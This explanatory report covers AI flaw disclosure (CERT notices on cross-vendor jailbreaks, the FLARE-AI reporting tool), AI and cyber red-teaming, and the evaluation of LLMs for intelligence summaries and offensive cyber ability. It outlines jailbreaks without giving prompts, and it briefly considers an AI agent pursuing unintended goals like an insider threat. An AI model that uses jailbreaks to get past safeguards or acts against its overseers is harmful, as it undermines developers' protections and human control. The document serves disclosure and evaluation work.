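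The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two ways of wording requests so that an LLM produces material its developer has tried to block. David Kuzsmar reported one jailbreak and Jacob Liddle the other, and each worked on several companies' models with almost no change in wording. The notice lists eight services affected by Kuzsmar's jailbreak and seven affected by Liddle's. The dates when the center notified vendors are public, but the date when it received the reports is not.

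| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication on April 25 | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 |
| Google | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |

The first five vendors had slightly more than the usual 45 days. X had much less, perhaps because someone discovered late that its Grok model was affected too. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of notified vendors.

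The CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. It was more concerned that they worked on so many services and that an attacker could use a legitimate product to hide harmful activity. The notice only outlines the technique.

The notice does not make clear what the vendors fixed. It says that various vendors provided statements and altered their services, but the only published statement is DeepSeek's. DeepSeek called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The center recorded the company as "not affected" by one jailbreak, although the same notice lists DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak worked. The other vendors may have replied privately. Customers of a hosted LLM usually can't check a version number to see whether they have the patch, as they could with ordinary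 software, and nobody outside the vendor can easily confirm that a change has worked.

The notice mentions neither AISIRT nor a CVE identifier. It is good evidence that the older process can reach many AI companies within weeks, but weaker evidence that the process gets the flaw fixed.

Other notices concern a single vendor. In January 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described another jailbreak. That November, CERT Coordination Center's *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (2025) warned that Retell AI's voice agents, which can hold telephone conversations, have too many permissions, and that attackers could use these for large-scale phishing and misinformation. Retell AI builds on OpenAI's models, but it could reduce the permissions without any change by OpenAI, and flaws in the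 software around a model are often easier to fix for this reason.

### FLARE-AI

Unlike Kuzsmar and Liddle, many AI researchers do not know where to send their reports. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source website that lets a person send one report to several organizations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that a researcher might spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organizations individually.

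The project goes back to an online workshop on October 28, 2024, organized by researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, many speakers wanted more legal and technical protection for outsiders who test AI systems. Researchers who probe a company's model may be breaking the company's terms of use, so reporting a flaw could mean admitting a violation. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also noted calls for standard evaluation practices and better terminology.

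McIlvenny spoke at the workshop and coauthored the paper that followed, on how people outside an AI company should disclose flaws in its systems. Participants had called for standardized flaw reports, disclosure programs and better ways to share the reports' contents. FLARE-AI is meant to provide a standard report and a way to share it. McIlvenny and Greg Strom, an SEI software engineer, advised the project and coauthored its technical paper.

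For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The amount of information the systems requested varied widely.

| Reporting system | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's only | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's only | 5 | 9–20 |
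| CERT Coordination Center | Any | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 |

Long forms discourage people from reporting flaws, but short ones leave out facts the recipient needs. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Developers told the researchers that "Claude," for example, might mean any of several models and versions, reached through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

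FLARE-AI deals with this by changing the form to suit the case. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. The reporter identifies the affected system and can add the type of flaw, its effects and the company policy it may violate, though only six fields are compulsory.

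The website then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that other programs can read and sort automatically. The reporter can download it or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, incident databases and coordinating bodies. FLARE-AI suggests some recipients based on the model named in the report. It does not store reports by default, so there is less for an attacker to steal. But the file may go to a dozen organizations before a fix exists, and any of them could leak it.

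VINCE is one possible destination, and Strom worked on the connection to it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from the CERT Coordination Center and AISIRT are then meant to review the report and, if the case warrants it, arrange disclosure with everyone affected. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notices. Reporting a flaw in one chatbot would thus set off a search for the same flaw in others, which few individuals have the contacts or time to do alone.

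At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration. Reports went only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, which Zhu and colleagues did not name. Security researchers had tried early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had found, which exposed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to determine whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. FLARE-AI is also designed for general-purpose AI, such as chatbots. An army unit that found a flaw in a secret drone detector could not reasonably send the details to companies and public databases, so it would need a closed channel with a similar form.

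### Red teams for AI and for computer networks

Disclosure starts after somebody has found a flaw, but an organization can also hire a red team to look for flaws before an enemy does. The red team has permission to attack a system as a real adversary would, so that the owner can strengthen it. Cybersecurity teams have done this for decades, while AI red-teaming developed separately and more recently.

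Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialized form of cyber red-teaming and that the two kinds of team should merge their work. They draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none of them described agreeing on terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the wider system, analyzing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

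A team of AI specialists testing the drone detector might spend a month looking for vehicles that the model misses, while a team of network specialists might break into the soldier's tablet and never examine the model. A real enemy would take the easiest route, which might be to steal a contractor's password and alter the training photographs. To find that route, a team needs to know both how to get into the contractor's network and how the altered photographs would affect the model.

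| What cyber teams should learn from AI teams | What AI teams should learn from cyber teams |
|---|---|
| How models fail, and how to test image and language systems | How to base a test on the goals and resources of a particular adversary |
| How to repeat and vary tests when behavior is uncertain | How to agree on written rules of engagement before starting |
| When to bring in psychologists, chemists or other experts | How to report flaws and share responsibility for fixing them |
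| How to protect testers from disturbing material | How to build tools that other teams can use and maintain |

Rules of engagement set out what the red team may attack, what it must leave alone and when it may publish. They also give testers legal protection, which many AI companies' usage policies do not offer to outside researchers. The adversary profile affects what counts as an important result. Some jailbreak researchers, for instance, measure small gains in success rate without checking whether the attacker could have found the same information through a web search.

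The literature review's numbers are less persuasive than the argument about easy routes. Companies often keep red-team reports confidential, so published papers may be a poor guide to what professional teams do. Sinha and colleagues report no trial of a merged team. A useful trial would compare the serious flaws found by a merged team with those found by two separate teams working on the same system with the same total budget.

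Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, see a growing disconnect between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security. Some researchers want separate disclosure centers for AI because they consider it different in kind from ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this view but reply that attackers do not care about the distinction, even if it is real, and that a new system would take longer and cost more than extending the existing one. The SEI has an interest in this answer, since it runs one of the main existing centers. Still, the jailbreak case supports the answer when it comes to reaching vendors, because the center was able to notify seven of them without any new institution. What happens after vendors are notified is a harder test of the SEI's position.

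### Flaws without a patch

A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, and the attack stops working once customers install the new version. Many AI flaws can't be fixed this way. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, but Sinha and colleagues see little progress in making models resistant to them.

Developers can usually make an attack less likely to succeed, but that may not be enough. Suppose a jailbreak works in 40% of attempts and a new filter cuts this to 2%. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

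1 − 0.98^n

With 50 attempts, the attacker still has a 64% chance of getting through. If the service blocks the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. The filter works much better with a limit on attempts, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

Security specialists call this layering of imperfect safeguards "defense in depth," and they already use it for some older flaws. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in modern processors with no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design but too widespread to replace. For both, engineers block known attacks and make new ones harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, along with designs that stay safe when the model fails. For example, a caller can't trick a voice agent into transferring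 money if the agent has no authority to do so.

They also suggest recording an unpatchable AI flaw as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability, much as CWE lists general types of mistake and CVE lists particular cases. A vendor could then report that it had blocked one jailbreak without implying that it could prevent all of them.

The disclosure timetable is harder to adapt. The 45-day wait makes sense when a fix is likely to arrive in that time. Sinha and colleagues propose longer timelines and wider coordination for flaws that have no fix, but a longer wait also keeps customers from adding their own safeguards. It may be better to publish early what the flaw can do and how to limit the damage, while withholding the attack details. The timetable is even harder to adapt for open models, which anyone can download, because their developers cannot recall or repair the copies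 other people already have.

### Harm without an attacker

An AI system can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. A chatbot may give dangerous advice to a person who asked an honest question. The planning assistant described earlier could send a convoy to a closed bridge because its records were a few hours old. Security work usually begins with an adversary, and a red team that studied only adversaries would have no reason to look for either problem.

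*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending disclosure from vulnerabilities to "flaws" in general. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behavior that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or undesirable effects. Under this definition, dangerous advice can count as a flaw even if the user meant no harm. FLARE-AI accepts reports of such flaws and uses a question about bad intent to separate them from security cases.

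The broader definition makes it harder to agree on what counts as a flaw. Two engineers can usually agree on whether a program lets a stranger read private files, but they may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer about medication broke a policy that the company never wrote down. A security team can confirm that the chatbot gave the answer, but it may need a doctor to judge whether the answer was dangerous. Security flaws in AI can also be hard to classify, report and fix because they often fall outside traditional threat models, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

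An AI agent might also pursue a goal its developers did not intend, making the software itself the adversary. Sinha and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, in which an employee misuses legitimate access. In 2025 they considered the risk small but likely to matter more as agents became more capable. The comparison suggests the usual precautions against insiders, including narrow permissions and a record of every action. But while an investigator can check a suspected employee's history and ask colleagues about motives, engineers still have only a limited ability to work out from a model's internal numbers why it acted as it did.

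## Evaluating language models for intelligence and cyber work

Engineers can learn little about an LLM from its internal numbers, so they judge it mainly by what it writes and does. This is difficult because many of its tasks have no single correct answer. The SEI began working on this problem for the intelligence agencies in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT.

### The Mayflower Project

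At the White House's request, ODNI began looking into uses for LLMs in the intelligence agencies. As part of that effort it sponsored the Mayflower Project at the SEI from May to September 2023, so it was still supporting the institute's AI work nearly three years after the national initiative began. The Software Engineering Institute's *Using Large Language Models in the National Security Realm* (2024), a podcast about the project, gives its three questions:

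- How could agencies set up a basic, stand-alone LLM?
- How could they customize LLMs for particular intelligence uses?
- How could they evaluate the trustworthiness of LLMs across those uses?

Shannon Gallagher, who led an AI engineering team at the SEI, discussed the findings with Rachel Dzombak in the podcast. The podcast notice does not describe the software the team built. *Assessing LLMs for High Stakes Applications*, an April 2024 conference paper by Gallagher and 11 SEI colleagues, probably drew on the project. Its abstract does not name Mayflower, but it covers the development, deployment and assessment of LLMs for intelligence reporting, which was also Mayflower's subject.

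Gallagher and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of the time were not trustworthy, secure or reliable enough for high-stakes work. They sorted the obstacles into three groups: unverified data and data leakage, fine-tuning and inference at scale, and reproducibility and assessment. They recommended that researchers prioritize test metrics, because better metrics would show how to improve the models. The abstract contains no test scores, so readers can't tell from it how badly the models did or which obstacle was the largest.

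Agencies want a stand-alone LLM, which runs on machines they control, because an analyst can't paste a secret report into a public chatbot, which would send the text to a company's computers. But a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold. The agency therefore needs at least two processors to serve even one analyst, and every extra conversation takes more memory. Running a trained model is called inference, and doing it for thousands of analysts at once is the "inference at scale" that Gallagher and colleagues found difficult.

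The simplest way to customize a model is to put instructions and a few examples in each request. Another is to have the model answer from retrieved records, as in the planning assistant described earlier. A third is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the agency's own text. Fine-tuning can teach a model the format and vocabulary of intelligence reports, but it changes numbers throughout the model, and nobody can then identify which ones hold a particular report.

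This causes a legal problem as well as a technical one. The rules for intelligence agencies assume that information moves in separate, traceable pieces that officials can tag, oversee and delete. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that this assumption no longer holds. If an agency has to delete a report about an American citizen, it can remove the report from a retrieval database in seconds, but it may have to retrain a model that it fine-tuned on the report. According to Fortune (2024), officials' worries included the privacy of Americans whose data might be embedded in an LLM and the possibility that an adversary could poison a commercial model before an agency adopted it.

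"Data leakage" can refer to a model revealing secret information in its answers. Engineers also use the term for test material that has ended up in the training data, which can inflate a model's score.

An LLM's answers are difficult to reproduce because the model normally chooses each fragment of text partly at random from a list of likely ones. An engineer can set the "temperature," which controls this randomness, to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely fragment. Even then, answers can vary, because small differences in how processors group their calculations can change which fragment ranks as most likely. An analyst who asks the same question twice may get two different summaries, and an investigator may be unable to recreate the one that led to a bad decision. Another group of SEI researchers, which also included Gallagher, calls non-reproducibility in machine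 learning a "myth" in the title of a post listed on the institute's *Artificial intelligence engineering* page. They explore configurations that make results more repeatable, so reproducibility depends partly on how carefully a team sets up its computers.

### What has changed since 2023

Some of these findings are now out of date. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) reported that national security documents often exceeded a standard model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Many models in mid-2023 accepted about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 3,000 English words. An engineer would have had to split a 50,000-word planning order into 17 pieces, and a model summarizing the third piece could not have seen an exception in the fifteenth. Leading models now accept around a million tokens, enough for about 15 such orders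 at once.

A model can overlook part of a document even when the whole document fits in its context window. A team can check for this by placing the same exception near the beginning, middle and end of an order in separate tests and seeing whether each summary includes it.

Running a model of a given ability also costs far less than it did in 2023, and the models that agencies can download and run themselves are much better. Agencies are using LLMs despite the judgment that they were unfit for high-stakes work. Feldman writes that analysts increasingly use them in classified settings to process raw intelligence, draft reports and find patterns in very large datasets. This use is evidence of demand more than of reliability. Unverified data and assessment are still problems, and they matter more now that analysts depend on the results.

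*Artificial Intelligence for Analysis* (Gleeson, 2023), published in the CIA's journal, warned that chatbots only mimic human intelligence and do not understand the data behind their answers. An agency doesn't have to settle whether models understand their data before it uses one. It can measure how often the model's summaries are wrong, as long as its test can detect the errors.

### A summary that scores well and is wrong

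Gallagher and SEI colleagues Swati Rallapalli and Tyler Brooks wrote an introduction to evaluating LLM summaries for high-stakes uses. They warn that using LLMs without human supervision and evaluation can lead to significant errors. Summaries are a good place to start evaluating because summarizing is one of the most obvious uses of an LLM in an office that receives more reports than its staff can read.

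The traditional measures count overlapping words. The best known is ROUGE, a family of scores from 0 to 1 that compare a machine's summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both summaries, even with other words in between. The original version of each score measures recall, or how much of the human summary the machine's version recovers:

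ROUGE-1 recall = matching words / words in the human summary

Suppose an analyst and two models summarize the same report of a battle. The analyst writes, "Government forces attacked rebel positions near the dam on Tuesday and captured the bridge."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Rebel forces attacked government positions near the dam on Tuesday and captured the bridge." | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.86 | No |
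| B. "On Tuesday, the army assaulted insurgents by the dam, taking the bridge." | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.29 | Yes |

Summary A reverses who attacked whom and who now holds the bridge. It gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it uses the same 14 words as the analyst. It has only 10 of the analyst's 13 word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 score is lower, but still more than three times that of the correct summary. Summary B loses points for using "army" instead of "government forces" and "taking" instead of "captured." *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example about the Apollo 11 moon landing, in which a wrong answer outscores a correct paraphrase.

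Newer scores such as BERTScore compare words using numerical representations of their meaning. B's synonyms would count for more under these scores, but A could still score highly because it uses the same words as the analyst and changes only their roles.

Word-overlap scores are still useful for routine checks. They take little computation and give the same result every time for the same text. If a model's average score on 500 old reports drops from 0.45 to 0.20 after a software update, something has probably gone wrong. But an agency should not use the scores to decide whether a summary is true. The scores also require a human-written summary for comparison, which an analyst reading this morning's reports won't have.

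### When to use human or model judges

Finding a reversed fact requires comparing the summary with the original report. Human experts can do this, but they are slow and may disagree. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, 1,000 summaries would take 250 hours. Small samples can miss rare errors. If 1% of a model's summaries contain a serious reversal, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The team would need to check about 300 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

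Another LLM can act as the judge. The simplest method is to ask it to rate the summary from 1 to 5, but such ratings can change from one run to the next. *FineSurE* (2024) describes a more structured method. The judge examines the summary sentence by sentence and compares it with a list of key facts, which gives three percentages:

- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain no factual error.
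- Completeness is the share of the key facts that the summary includes.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that carry a key fact.

The judge also labels the type of error, such as a wrong person or group, a wrong action, or a wrong time or place. It should mark summary A as an "entity error" because the summary swaps the government and the rebels. With GPT-4 as the judge, the structured method gave much more consistent scores over three runs than general ratings did.

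The percentages can still be misleading. A five-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 80% for faithfulness whether the mistake concerns the color of a truck or which side holds the bridge. An agency needs to decide which facts matter most and score them separately. It also needs to find out how good the judge is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and the judge catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the sound ones. People then need to read only the 65 flagged summaries, which include 16 of the 20 with errors. The other four are among the 935 summaries the judge approved, and a random check of 100 of those would probably miss all four. A team can measure the miss rate with less work by planting errors, for example by swapping the two sides in 200 correct summaries and counting how many the judge catches.

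A model judge is most useful for sorting large numbers of summaries. People need to check the summaries that will affect an important decision, and to check the judge itself whenever the subject or the models change. A judge built on the same model as the summarizer may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way the summarizer did.

Intelligence analysis must meet standards beyond factual accuracy. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires it to be objective, independent of political considerations and traceable to its sources. In *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a page of research questions from Air University, the intelligence office of an Air Force wing asks how to verify that an LLM meets these standards. Traceability is the easiest to check if each sentence links to a passage in the source, because a reader can see whether the passage supports the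 sentence. Objectivity is harder to check. A summary can turn one person's guess into a fact, for example by saying that a bridge is open when the report says only that one official believes it "may be open". It can also leave out all the evidence for one side of a dispute, even if every sentence is accurate.

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares LLM-written situation reports, the short updates that staff send during a crisis, with reports written by people. As its title suggests, a report can cover every expected heading and still contain claims that its sources don't support.

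### Fourteen recommendations with OpenAI

OpenAI approached the SEI in 2023 to better understand the safety of its models, particularly how to evaluate their cybersecurity ability. The result was *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*, published in February 2024. Jeff Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Sam Perl of the SEI's CERT Division wrote it with Joel Parish and Girish Sastry of OpenAI.

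Evaluators at the time relied heavily on exam questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had done very well on a common exam for penetration testers, the specialists whom companies hire to break into their networks. Perl's objection was that a model might know a lot, "but does it know how to deploy it correctly in the right order"? Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* describes the three kinds of knowledge that the team wanted evaluators to test, as they would with a human specialist:

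- Theoretical knowledge is textbook information. A test might ask what a firewall does.
- Practical knowledge is the ability to solve a self-contained problem, such as finding the flaw in a short program.
- Applied knowledge is the ability to reach a larger goal in an open-ended situation, such as getting into a company's network without a map of it.

OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity* reprints the team's 14 recommendations, which fall into four groups. The right-hand column applies each to an invented test of whether an LLM can find an intruder from a network's activity logs.

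| Group | Recommendation | In the log test |
|---|---|---|
| Define the real task | 1. Start with how people do it | List an analyst's steps, from the first odd login to the final report |
| | 2. Be careful with existing datasets | Don't let a ready-made set of logs decide what the test covers |
| | 3. Consider the intended use | Decide whether the model will work alone or advise an analyst |
| Represent it properly | 4. Choose the right scope | Don't treat spotting one bad login as tracing a whole intrusion |
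| | 5. Build the infrastructure | Set up a practice network that the model can search |
| | 6. Give the model the aids people have, where appropriate | Let it read manuals and run scripts |
| | 7. Leave out aids that exist only in exams | Don't reveal that there is exactly one intruder |
| Make the test robust | 8. Settle the grading in advance | Define a correct finding before the first run |
| | 9. Vary the inputs realistically | Rename the computers and reorder unrelated events |
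| | 10. Watch for contaminated training data | Use an intrusion that nobody has described online |
| Present results fairly | 11. Avoid sweeping claims | Don't generalize from one company's logs to all networks |
| | 12. Estimate the best and worst cases | Report results for the best and worst instructions |
| | 13. Watch for bias in the choice of models | Test several current models or limit the claim |
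| | 14. Separate ability from risk | Don't call the model dangerous without a threat model |

Most of this is also good advice for testing people or ordinary software, but Recommendations 9 and 10 address problems more specific to LLMs. Renaming a computer can sharply change an LLM's performance, though it would hardly affect a human analyst. Public descriptions of known flaws are also common in training data, so a model may recognize a flaw from a description on a website when the evaluators think it found the flaw by reasoning.

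Gennari and colleagues could not yet carry out all of the paper's recommendations. According to Carnegie Mellon University, an evaluation would need thousands or even millions of questions, and the tools to generate enough practical and applied scenarios did not exist. The SEI team also expected LLMs to eventually support human specialists, not work on their own.

Lau wanted evaluators to look beyond the model, at the system containing it or at how much it helps a person. Finkelstein (2025), in Carnegie Mellon slides on dialogue systems, similarly distinguishes the qualities of a language model from those of an application built on it. For example, if analysts alone find 75% of intrusions and the model alone finds 80%, the two together might find 90%, or only 70% if the analysts waste time on the model's false alarms. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases by testing only the model.

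*The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the think tank CSIS, goes further and says defense organizations should test AI systems as they would junior staff officers, by how well they interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity. This fits the SEI's advice to start with how people do the task. The comparison is imperfect, because an officer who understands an order will probably still understand it when it is reworded, while an LLM may not. An army that uses one model everywhere may also get the same mistake in every headquarters at once.

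### From puzzles to whole networks

Within two years, models had become much better at practical tests. A common type is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a small, deliberately flawed program or computer to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. When models score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, so evaluators moved on to applied tests.

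By late 2026, government evaluators were testing models on whole simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was well secured and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

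This test follows much of the 2024 advice. Evaluators compared several models on a complete intrusion, using infrastructure the institute had built for it. Nobody had planted a route into the network, so the models could not simply have remembered a published solution. The result also shows that two of the SEI team's judgments are out of date, because the tools for applied tests now exist and models can carry out a long attack by themselves. The split between theoretical, practical and applied knowledge has held up better, as each new kind of test has revealed abilities that the previous kind could not measure.

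The SEI's advice on presenting results also applies to the British test. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the models would succeed against a company whose staff were watching and could disconnect a computer. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The evaluators had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to test what a model can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

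Applied tests also can't easily include thousands of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt, so at that price a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. Evaluators can often run only a few attempts, and even perfect results from so few leave some doubt. If a model succeeds in 10 runs out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

### Ability and risk

Evaluators probably find the last of the 14 recommendations, to separate ability from risk, the hardest to follow. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) distinguish the two in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They write that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and estimate its consequences. A test of a model's ability covers the first of these and only some of the second.

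How often criminals use a new ability depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more people at once, requires less skill and gets past existing defenses. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, whether the method is new and whether it allows people to carry out attacks who could not have done so before. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. LLMs could write convincing phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing that year. Writing the emails may never have been the difficult part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that criminals depended more on things like free internet domains, since reported phishing fell suddenly after one provider shut down.

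They then tested models as an attacker's assistant by asking them 100 realistic technical questions. The models usually agreed to answer and were moderately accurate, and the researchers judged the risk to be moderate. That judgment dates from January 2025, and both the models and the attackers have changed since. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The center said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's terms, the frequency had risen because AI had cut costs and allowed more attacks at once.

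This way of thinking gives an evaluator a better starting point than a list of available tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends starting with a threat model and basing the evaluation on it. An agency worried about a foreign intelligence service might test whether a model can stay hidden in a network for a month, while one worried about petty criminals might test whether a beginner can use the model's advice.

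Even a well-designed threshold will need revision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, considers it inherently difficult to say when cyber ability becomes an extreme risk, because flaws and defenses keep changing. An ability that seems alarming one year may be a normal part of defensive work the next. Whether it becomes one can depend on who gets the ability first, which evaluators cannot determine by testing the model alone.

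### Agents and the Aegis-4 prototype

When software acts directly on an LLM's output, a mistake can cause harm without a person acting on it first. Slides in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models* include a case in which drones use an LLM to turn text messages into commands. If the model confuses the government's positions with the rebels', as summary A did, the drones may fly to the wrong ones. The center's researchers found that existing benchmarks were too narrow, that overall scores were little help in understanding how models behave, and that testers lacked mature ways to decide how much testing was enough.

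An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, usually using other software. SEI staff helped build a set of agents called Aegis-4 for Major Gabrielle Nesburg, an Air Force fellow at Carnegie Mellon. Weingartner (2026), in *Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow*, names Katie Robinson as the SEI's project lead, Violet Turri as a software developer and Dustin Updike as engineering lead.

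Nesburg, who had spent nearly a decade in intelligence and cyber operations, found that network defenders often start with a vague aim such as "find malicious activity" and then collect a lot of data without knowing which decisions it should support. Good planning is mentally demanding and hard to do on a large scale. Aegis-4 divides the planning among four agents. The table shows an invented example about an air base.

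| Agent's job | Example of its output |
|---|---|
| Describe the network and the mission | Thursday's flights depend on the computer that orders fuel |
| Decide what the defenders need to know | Is anyone using stolen passwords to reach that computer? |
| Link the question to enemy behavior and to the data that would reveal it | An intruder would log in at unusual hours, so the defenders need login records |
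| Check the placement of sensors | No sensor records logins on the fuel computer, so the defenders should add one |

The agents prepare a plan for people to review, and Nesburg intends them to complement human judgment. This makes Aegis-4 less dangerous than an agent that can change a network, but errors can still pass from one agent to the next. If the first agent overlooks the fuel computer, the other three may produce a detailed plan to protect the wrong machine. If each agent does its part correctly 95% of the time and none catches another's mistakes, the whole plan will be right only about 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power).

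Nesburg tested the prototype at an event of US Cyber Command's AI task force, where network defenders and analysts compared it with their usual manual planning. Weingartner reports no measured results, so Aegis-4 is evidence that a small team can build such a system within an academic year, but not that its plans are better than manual ones. Military leaders whom Nesburg briefed rightly asked how to validate the output, how to keep people in control and how well the system performs in real conditions.

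One way to answer the first question would be to give the same practice network, with hidden intruders, to teams that plan by hand and teams that use Aegis-4. Graders who don't know which team wrote which plan could count how many of the intruders' actions each plan would have detected. They should also count how many of the agents' errors the reviewers corrected. Without that number, nobody would know whether a good plan came from the software or from an expert who rewrote it.

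### Why agents are harder to test

Six months before Weingartner described Aegis-4, more than 40 experts met at the Brookings Institution in Washington for a workshop that Brookings held with Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an account of the workshop, concludes that many existing evaluation practices suit agents poorly because they were developed for models with fixed or narrow tasks. Dzombak, who had discussed Mayflower for the SEI, is a coauthor.

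The participants did not agree on a definition of an agent. Tabassi and colleagues recommend describing a system by how independently it acts, how much it learns and how far it pursues goals, because calling it an agent does not change what it can do. Aegis-4 would rank fairly low on independence, while a model that breaks into a network on its own would rank high.

Consistency is among the main difficulties in testing agents. An agent may take a different route each time it attempts a task, so a single accuracy score is a poor guide to how it will perform next time. If an agent completes a task in 80% of attempts, it has only a 33% chance of completing it five times in a row, which matters more to a user who needs the job done every day. Longer tasks are also harder to complete reliably. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and never corrects an error has only a 37% chance of finishing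 100 steps without a mistake. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so evaluators need to measure how often they recover as well as how often they err.

Tabassi and colleagues compared the field to the Wright brothers' era, when flights impressed spectators but nobody could have run an airline. The comparison is already out of date for some well-defined tasks, as the British network test illustrates, but it is still reasonable for agents that work for weeks among people who change their minds. Most existing tests last minutes or hours. Over longer periods, an agent builds up information from its earlier steps, and one wrong note on Monday can affect everything it does until Friday. An agent that remembers its users is even harder to test, because it may behave differently for each of them.

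The workshop also discussed cost. An agent can often improve its score by reading and writing more text before it acts, so a fair comparison has to include what each result cost. Suppose one agent solves 82% of tasks at $2 per task attempted and another solves 85% at $40. The second scores higher, but an agency with 10,000 routine tasks would pay $380,000 more for 300 extra successes. The more expensive agent might be the better choice for an agency protecting a single weapons network.

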